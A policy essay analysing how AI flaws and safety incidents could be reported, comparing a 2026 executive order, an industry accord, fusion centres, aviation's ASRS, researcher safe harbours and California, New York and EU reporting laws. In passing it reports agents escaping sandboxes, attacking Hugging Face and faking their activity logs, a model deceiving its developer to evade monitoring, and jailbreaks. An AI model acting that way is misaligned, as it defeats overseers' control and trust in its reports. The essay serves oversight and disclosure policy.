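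Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattack and defence, and to set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials. Secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the tests, but it also means that a developer may never learn exactly why its model crossed the threshold, and that outsiders cannot check whether its competitors faced the same standard. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be designated.

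Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is "covered". The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

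The review period of up to 30 days ends at this limited release, which may come well before the public launch. A developer could offer as little as a week. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that Trump withdrew one in May partly because of its longer window. The choice of partners may matter more than the length of the review, because a bank that gets a powerful model before criminals have anything similar can find and fix its weaknesses first. Mondaq points out that the order contains no criteria for deciding who qualifies as a partner.

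In return, developers get some protection, because access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. But under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on another law or a separate contract. Diana Kelley, security chief of the company Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that coordinated disclosure of software flaws matured only after organisations added intake channels, timelines and safe-harbour terms. The order has a timeline for review and the start of an intake channel, but no safe harbour for companies.

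Independent testers might even be worse off. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally, under statutes that include the main federal anti-hacking law. The section makes no exception for good-faith researchers.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of new models. With this clause, the administration assured industry that the review would stay voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

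The assurance did not remove the government's other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls, a power outside section 3, to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and a version with more safeguards, Fable 5. According to Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Anthropic disputed the decision and described the trigger as a narrow jailbreak that did not work universally. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Alder wants to report a jailbreak, so its lawyers would surely ask what stops the government from withdrawing its model too, and nothing in the order would reassure them.

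### The framework that followed

The administration roughly met its deadline for the framework but did not publish it. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at a meeting the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The official gave no details of its contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret more than a month later.

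By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked for the framework's release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview that big companies received. The criticism that industry centres become clubs for large firms therefore applies to this government scheme too. Private bodies do better in one respect, since a small bank can read FS-ISAC's rules before it joins, while a small AI developer could not read the framework the government might want it to follow.

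The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could be serious for Britain, whose institute depends on early access to American models.

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The order explicitly denies creating one, but after the events of June a developer might well hesitate to refuse a review by officials who can take its product off the market. Whether that amounts to a licence depends on what happens to a developer that refuses, which no public document specifies.

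### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the White House turned from testing models to asking companies to supervise themselves. The accord of 29 September is a single page and has no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of control to which it commits each company. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

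All four layers operate inside one company. If Alder's auditor discovered the prompting method, the layers would provide no way to warn anyone else. The accord's closest provision to an information-sharing arrangement is a promise that the signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warns that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow the pace of development. A government can host such meetings, but that alone does not exempt the participants from competition law.

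Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

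The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

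The part of the plan most relevant to an AI security centre is a reporting system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is responsible for building it, and laboratories would use it to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system is much broader than Gold Eagle. It would cover Alder's prompting method and presumably the Force's first case, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications.

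The Force's leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". This warning may speed up reports from firms that want to stay on good terms with the government, but it doesn't define what they must report or protect them when they do. Since the chairman of the FTC helps to lead the Force, a developer that reports a failure might also be disclosing it to an agency that can investigate the company. Michael could deal with this by restricting who sees the reports and how other agencies may use them.

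At the Force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, CNA reported. On 3 December members met the six signatories to set dates for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance. The published account of the meeting gives no date for the reporting system.

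The meeting also produced something like an advisory. In a White House statement, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Banks and hospitals that rely on encryption would want to know this, and they have more reason to believe it from the government than from the companies that made the discoveries. But a proper advisory would also tell them which systems to check and what to do.

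### A fusion centre for threats

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants a permanent body for this kind of exchange. She calls it an AI threat fusion center. In American government, analysts from different organisations use fusion centres to combine what they know about a threat. Hers would connect the government with the companies that build the most advanced models.

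Hersman's main example is the dispute over Mythos. The government and the company had no standard process or shared set of facts, so they made up the rules as they went along, which she calls a "pickup game". Legal complications and obstacles to sharing information made the dispute worse. She thinks the government's use of control seemed punitive and arbitrary, and that trust between the two sides is now low. A standing centre would let officials and developers examine a jailbreak together and debate how serious it was before anyone decided to withdraw a model.

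Hersman also argues that Washington has prepared for only one kind of emergency. The clearinghouse and the classified tests both deal with cyber risks, where attacks are common, the route from a model's ability to its misuse is fairly clear, and organisations for sharing information already exist. In biology, the route to misuse is less clear, real cases are rare, and Hersman says that government and industry have no established way to exchange information about them. She cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading models outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, but acknowledges that it measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

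The case for government is strongest when recognising a danger requires information from both a developer and an intelligence agency. A developer may see a user asking a series of odd questions about a virus and not know whether to worry. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile state has a laboratory working on that virus but be unaware of the questions. Neither could recognise the danger alone, and a competitor's safety team could not supply the agency's intelligence. Hersman notes that three research institutes have made related proposals, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's call for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

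The argument depends on classified information reaching developers. Much of it would have to stay with a few employees who hold security clearances, and they may be unable to tell the engineers who could fix the model why a change is urgent. Intelligence agencies also tend to protect their sources by sharing less detail. A fusion centre that collected reports from industry and returned only vague warnings would soon receive fewer reports. Like any central store of information about flaws, it would also attract attackers, a risk that the Congressional Research Service raises about federal systems.

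A fusion centre could handle only the small number of threats that require secret intelligence, while another body took routine reports of model flaws from developers, academics and small businesses. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the cyber-insurance company Cowbell, told Infosecurity Magazine that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee advanced models by itself. He suggested a public-private body funded by the laboratories and backed by a regulator's authority. That funding might overcome the limits of CAISI's $10 million budget, but developers that fear what the government will do with their reports would still have reason to withhold them.

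## The case for an independent body that takes confidential reports

Many people who discover flaws in AI models are outside testers, or employees with no say in what their company discloses. Supporters of an independent centre argue that these people will report only to a body that neither competes with them nor can punish them. A graduate student who reported to a centre run by developers would be giving her findings to the companies that can close her account. If the government ran the centre, an engineer would be describing his employer's mistake, and perhaps his own, to officials who may investigate both.

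External researchers have found many weaknesses in released AI models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists some that involve languages scarce in training data, and others that let customers remove a model's safeguards undetected through the developer's own fine-tuning service, which is meant for training a model further. Several of the paper's authors did this research themselves and would benefit from the protection they propose, but anyone can check the published attacks.

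At present, reports of flaws in AI systems often fail to reach the right people. People either email the developer and never hear of the flaw again or post it on social media to shame the company, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). In their 2026 survey of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who look for flaws did not know which reporting channels existed, even at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses people further.

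Employees can see things that outsiders cannot, and the engineer reading the logs may be the only witness to a near miss. There is little evidence yet on whether AI engineers would report near misses to an outside body, so supporters point to aviation, where front-line staff have done so for 50 years.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

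The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can suspend a pilot's licence, wanted to collect such warnings. According to the FAA's *NASA Reporting*, it soon recognised that its enforcement role would stop people from trusting a system it ran. So it asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots and had researchers who studied human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it and NASA running it. Securing strong immunity for reporters took a "significant bureaucratic battle", according to the pilots' association AOPA. The rules specifically name NASA as the recipient of reports. NASA is a federal agency, so ASRS is independent of the regulator but not of the government.

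Anyone may report to NASA, including mechanics, flight attendants and drone operators, though most reports come from pilots. Suppose a pilot mishears a controller and climbs through an altitude she should have held. If she wants immunity, she must file a report within ten days of the event, or of when she knew or should have known about it. The form has space for her account of what happened and a strip for her name and contact details. An analyst can use those details to contact her before the strip is returned. NASA date-stamps the strip and sends it back as proof that she reported, and it keeps no copy of the strip.

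According to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), a presentation by the system's director, two specialists screen each report within three days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, in both cases with the reporter's name still attached. Analysts remove the names of people and companies and other identifying details from all other reports, and make dates and times less exact. They also match reports of the same event from different people, such as a pilot and a controller. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA had never breached this confidentiality.

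When a report suggests a hazard that someone should fix, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to act. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Thirteen of the alerts concerned an airport's facilities or procedures, and eight concerned air traffic control. NASA cannot order a repair. It does not verify the reports either, as its *ASRS Database Online* explains, and leaves that to the authorities who receive the alerts. Confidentiality makes verification harder because nobody can question a reporter whose name NASA has not kept. An older paper, *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes a review by the FAA and NASA that found the alert process needed improvement. The paper names the limits set by immunity and confidentiality as the main obstacles to progress. Many of the reports that do not lead to alerts still go into the public database,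 a monthly newsletter and research studies.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Second, if the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake from another source, such as radar or a controller, it may still find that she committed a violation but will not fine her or suspend her licence. To qualify for this second protection, she must have made the mistake inadvertently and be able to prove that she reported it in time, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. It also excludes crimes, accidents and events that reveal a lack of qualification or competence.

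Based on intake in 2025, ASRS should receive about 126,000 reports a year, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, an official filing. Processing them costs roughly $3 million a year, less than a third of the budget of NIST's AI testing centre. But only about 15 per cent of the reports come directly from individuals. Airlines forward the rest from their own staff reporting programmes. To receive a similar number of reports, an AI centre would probably need developers to run such programmes too and agree to forward what they collect.

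Reports to ASRS have helped bring about safety changes, including the 1981 rule against distracting the crew during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can say how many crashes the system has prevented.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The industry's draft for the SAFE exchange presents ASRS as a model. ASRS excludes accidents, although the Linux Foundation's announcement of the draft describes it as a way to analyse and respond to them. Under ASRS's rules, a report of the attack on Hugging Face would have gone to investigators with the reporter's name attached. Hooey also stresses that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. It suits an engineer who wants others to learn from a near miss much better than one who believes her company is hiding something.

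Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Once NASA removes the airline's name from a report about a misheard clearance, any of thousands of pilots could have written it. A report about an advanced agent that nearly escaped from a training environment could have come from only a few companies, and perhaps a dozen people at the company would have known about the incident. The technical details that would make the report useful to other laboratories would also identify its source. The centre could wait until it had several similar reports and publish them together, but that would delay the warning.

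Airlines also share operating procedures, unlike AI developers. Crews from different airlines fly the same approaches, use the same charts and talk to the same controllers, so TWA's pilots could have used United's warning unchanged. Each AI developer has its own models, test environments and monitoring. A report that a filter failed in one company's environment may be of little use to a company without that filter. These differences matter less for flaws in the models themselves. Ruth Appel, a researcher at Stanford, told Stanford HAI that flaws in one system often turn up in others with similar training data or designs. A prompting method that defeats one model's safeguards is therefore a better subject for an ASRS-style warning than a mistake in one laboratory's set-up.

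The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it can suspend their licences. AI engineers don't need a licence, so a regulator could not offer them the same immunity. They are more likely to fear that their employer will dismiss or sue them.

A system that NASA runs for railway workers may be a closer model. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System rests on agreements between the Federal Railroad Administration and individual railways, and NASA lists protection from employer action among the benefits of reporting. The system receives about 4,000 reports a year. There are so few leading AI developers that a centre could negotiate a similar agreement with each. Developers might also want protection when they forward reports. The FAA has given aviation companies some protection through a separate programme, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, which notes that the order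 leaves ASRS in place.

Outside testers would get almost nothing from a copy of ASRS. Its immunity covers only inadvertent violations, and a tester who gets a chatbot to break its rules does so on purpose. Outside testers need a researcher safe harbour instead.

### What the law and the companies allow

American law puts such testers at legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits, and in many cases prosecutions, over unauthorised access to a computer. Lawyers disagree about how it applies to someone who only types clever prompts, but AI companies have already accused critics of hacking. Longpre and colleagues note that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, partly by arguing that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence.

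Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. It helps someone who looks for a way to steal data from a chatbot, but may not help someone who tests whether the chatbot gives racist answers, because racist answers are not obviously a security flaw. The policy also does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress. The executive order of June 2026 does not exempt researchers from its push against AI-assisted hacking.

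Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and software is usually copyrighted. Security researchers obtained an exemption. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who rules on exemptions every three years, rejected a petition for another that would cover research into bias in generative AI.

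Most testers are more likely to lose an account than to lose a lawsuit. In March 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that outsiders were doing, such as getting past a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but to protect the other researchers they give details only of the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of existing works, and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

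The authors believe that such suspensions lead researchers to choose safer subjects and share findings only with friends. They base this on informal discussions with colleagues and admit that the sample leaves out anyone the risk had already put off. The sample therefore cannot show how much research never took place.

The protection some companies offered in 2024 mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account. Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, though the scope was still ambiguous, according to the paper. Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbour.

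By 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had programmes that took reports of vulnerabilities from outsiders. Some companies also pay for findings through bug bounties. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, says it supported one with Anthropic for flaws in AI. But Google's programme accepts only three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere, and among the three developers only Anthropic accepted anonymous reports, according to the 2026 survey by Longpre and colleagues. A company can also choose which kinds of flaw to pay for and close the account of someone who finds another kind.

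### Two promises to outside testers

The 2024 paper asks developers to make two public commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under section 1201 and waive the terms of service that forbid such testing. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

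The second commitment is a technical safe harbour, which protects the tester's account. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research and would not restrict research merely because the results might embarrass it. A tester who lost her account could appeal through a transparent process, and the company would restore the account if it found it had penalised good-faith research.

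In return, testers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A tester who came across other people's private data would have to stop, report it at once and delete any copies.

The authors' most important condition for the legal safe harbour is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. Otherwise, it could promise protection to all testers and then withdraw it from one whose findings made the news.

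Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection depends on how people behave, whoever they are. This is their reply to critics who might worry that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose the protection when a court examined what they had done. The company could still enforce its policies against misuse, and a malicious user would face the same legal risk as before.

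This reply is convincing for lawsuits, because a court hears a case after the event and can look at the evidence. It is weaker for account suspensions, which a company has to decide on while the prompts are still arriving. A researcher testing whether a model will help make a pathogen types much the same prompts as someone who wants the pathogen, so a company that waits for proof of bad intent may act too late.

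The authors accept that telling the two apart is difficult and suggest two ways to do it. In the first, universities and non-profits would vet researchers in advance, give them access through the organisation's own account keys, and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for academics who study Meta's user data. In the second, the company could suspend an account first but would have to explain the decision and allow an appeal, ideally with independent reviewers.

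Advance review seems the better choice for the most dangerous subjects, because an appeal can restore an account but cannot take back an answer the model has already given. But advance review would bring back some of the gatekeeping that the authors want to end. They warn that companies might choose only a few partner organisations or leave out their critics. An independent centre could choose the partners instead.

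No developer can promise immunity from prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, even to test a model, and the authors say that full protection may require a statute. A developer also cannot waive anyone else's legal claims, so if a tester's agent entered a hospital's network, the hospital could still take legal action against the tester.

### One report for every developer

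In 2025 many of the same researchers addressed how to handle the flaws that testers find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* had 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security, according to the Knight Institute, which has long campaigned for researcher safe harbours. The paper proposes a standard report form and good-faith rules for the people who use it. Developers would run disclosure programmes that protect testers from lawsuits and account bans. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports between companies and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them.

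Public databases already do a small part of this work. Anyone can report problems with any company's AI to the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, AVID and a monitor run by the OECD. In the 2026 survey, all four allowed reports to become public, but only the AI Incident Database accepted them anonymously, and only the OECD's monitor coordinated with other organisations. These databases help journalists and researchers learn what has gone wrong before, but they are poorly suited to reports of a working jailbreak that nobody has fixed. Publishing the method would help attackers, and a vague entry would not help the developers.

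Longpre and colleagues have since built a version of the standard form, called FLARE-AI. A tester fills in as few as six required fields and can send the result to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies at once, or download it and send it herself. She first states whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, FLARE-AI directs her to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. The team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers try the form on flaws they had already found. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the website as a demo, so it is too early to know how many people will use it.

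FLARE-AI can also send reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has long handled software vulnerabilities. Its specialists will review each report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure among the affected companies, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director there who advised the project, points out that someone who finds a flaw in one model usually isn't checking whether other companies' models share it. CERT/CC can do that check, which makes it the closest US equivalent to the coordination centre that the 2025 paper proposed.

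CERT/CC cannot grant immunity, though. Suppose a student, rather than the developer's own red team, had discovered the prompting method that defeats Alder's safeguards. With FLARE-AI, she could fill in one form instead of five and leave out her name. Alder could still search its logs for the account used to enter the prompts and close that account, unless it had promised not to.

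## The case for reporting required by law

The main argument for a legal duty to report is that a voluntary centre will hear least about the failures that would harm a firm most if reported, because firms weigh that harm against what they would gain from reporting. These are often the failures that other people most need to know about.

Suppose one of Alder's agents leaves its test environment and copies another company's customer records. If Alder reports this, it can expect lawsuits, an investigation and awkward questions from its customers. A company safe harbour could prevent some of the lawsuits, but no statute can stop customers from leaving. A legal duty to report adds a penalty for hiding the event. Alder's rivals have the same duty, so Alder is less likely to lose business to a competitor that had a similar accident and kept quiet.

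Without a legal duty to report, outsiders also can't tell whether a firm that reports nothing has had no incidents or has kept them private. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, only it and Anthropic had publicly admitted that models had escaped containment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that this did not mean other developers had had no escapes. If the law required reports, a firm that filed none would either have nothing to report or be breaking the law, and a regulator could investigate which.

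### What existing laws require

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires AI developers to report serious failures. Illinois has a similar law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The EU's duties come from its AI Act of 2024 and a code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act.

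A US federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), covers organisations that suffer cyberattacks, including many that an AI agent might break into. Its duties are not yet in force, so private companies still report to CISA voluntarily. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, then missed three target dates for the final version. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

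| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code | US: CIRCIA, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers above the same threshold | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | About 316,000 organisations in 16 critical sectors |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", usually involving death, injury or catastrophic damage | A "critical safety incident", apparently defined much as in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment |
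| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | CISA |
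| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law; the state may pass reports to other agencies | Exempt from public-records law; the office may pass reports to other agencies | Officials must protect confidential information, including trade secrets | Exempt from public-records law, with limits on use by regulators |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Subpoena, then action in court |

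California's $1 million penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it amounts to less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must also report, but the act sets no fine for failing to. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* is the source for New York's fines. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that only New York's attorney general can enforce its act, because individuals have no right to sue under it.

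A single event could trigger several of these deadlines. If Alder's agent escaped its control and shut down equipment in a New York hospital, causing a patient's death, Alder would have 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. Once CIRCIA is in force, the hospital would have 72 hours to tell CISA. A national centre could simplify this. Both states may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own rules if they designate it as a substitute and its reporting requirements are about as strict as theirs or stricter. A developer that followed the federal rules would then satisfy both states, though it would have to send New York a copy of each report. The national reporting standards that the Super Intelligence Force is preparing could become that substitute if they are strict enough.

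### Control incidents and near misses

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident, three of which involve actual harm. A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) or a loss of control of a model if either causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If a thief copied an entire model, the developer would therefore not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt.

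The remaining trigger requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that falsified its logs before a monitor stopped it might qualify, so this trigger can cover some control incidents and even some near misses. It would not cover an agent that openly broke into another company's server and injured nobody.

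At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's text excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The attack might have fitted the deception trigger, because the research non-profit METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, but METR published this more than two weeks after Snow spoke. The state would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

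An earlier version of New York's bill would have set a wider duty, requiring reports of potential serious harm even before an incident, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. Amendments in 2026 then brought the law closer to California's, reduced the penalties and narrowed the group of developers it covers, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

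Of the three laws for AI developers, the EU's rules cover control incidents best. The AI Act by itself requires a report only after harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law. But the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the model copying its own weights out of the company. This would probably cover an agent that broke into another firm's servers, but it would not cover one that a monitor stopped before it got in, because these deadlines apply only to events that have already happened.

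CIRCIA requires the organisation that suffers an incident to report it, so a hospital would have to report an agent that seriously disrupted its network, whether or not it knew whose agent it was. The developer would have to report only if it belonged to a covered sector and its own systems suffered a substantial incident. National Law Review explains that the event must "actually" jeopardise an information system or the information on it, which excludes near misses.

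### How many reports the laws have produced

No official count of reports exists yet. Cal OES must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York must do so from January 2028. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that no leading company had met the law's thresholds when it passed.

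A first total of zero could mean that nothing serious had happened, that companies had broken the law or that the thresholds were too high. The last explanation is plausible, because California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the state's allegations.

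The public will learn little about individual events in any case. Critics told CalMatters (2025) that SB 53 falls short of full public visibility. Outside engineers could not learn from a case they see only as part of a yearly total, so a centre would have to turn the confidential reports into advisories. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to issue such advisories.

A reporting duty also needs some way to expose firms that ignore it, and SB 53 relies partly on employees for this. It protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These protections don't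 cover most of the people who might notice a danger or violation, including contractors.

### California's plans for audits and wider duties

An outside auditor might find an incident that a company failed to report. In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

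It is unconfirmed whether passing an audit gives a firm legal protection. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries. Neither CBS News nor the governor's account in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) mentions such a defence in the law he signed. The defence could encourage firms to accept audits, but could also weaken the legal pressure on them to fix problems an auditor missed.

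Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (quoted by CalMatters). The recommendations in the resulting report, published in November, would widen the duty to report and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. The state would license auditors and might assign them to developers. A METR employee told the state senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

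None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Some version of it may have political support, since Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". OpenAI's leaders, who opposed a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, have called for a stronger SB 53, Mission Local reported.

The same report proposes letting officials halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. A developer could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A developer's own incident report could supply the evidence for such an order, which makes a penalty for failing to report more necessary but also gives the developer a stronger reason to understate an event's seriousness.

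### Whether duties make reports worse

Critics of legal duties expect lawyers to write the reports, send them as late as possible and include as little as the law permits, and lawyers' advice to companies gives this some support. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises firms preparing for CIRCIA to involve lawyers in assessing incidents, to make the assessment part of a "privileged internal investigation", whose contents the firm can often keep from a court. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) recommends that outside lawyers direct even the rehearsals. The advice is sensible for the client, but it could prevent other laboratories from seeing the engineers' frank account of what went wrong, which they would learn most from.

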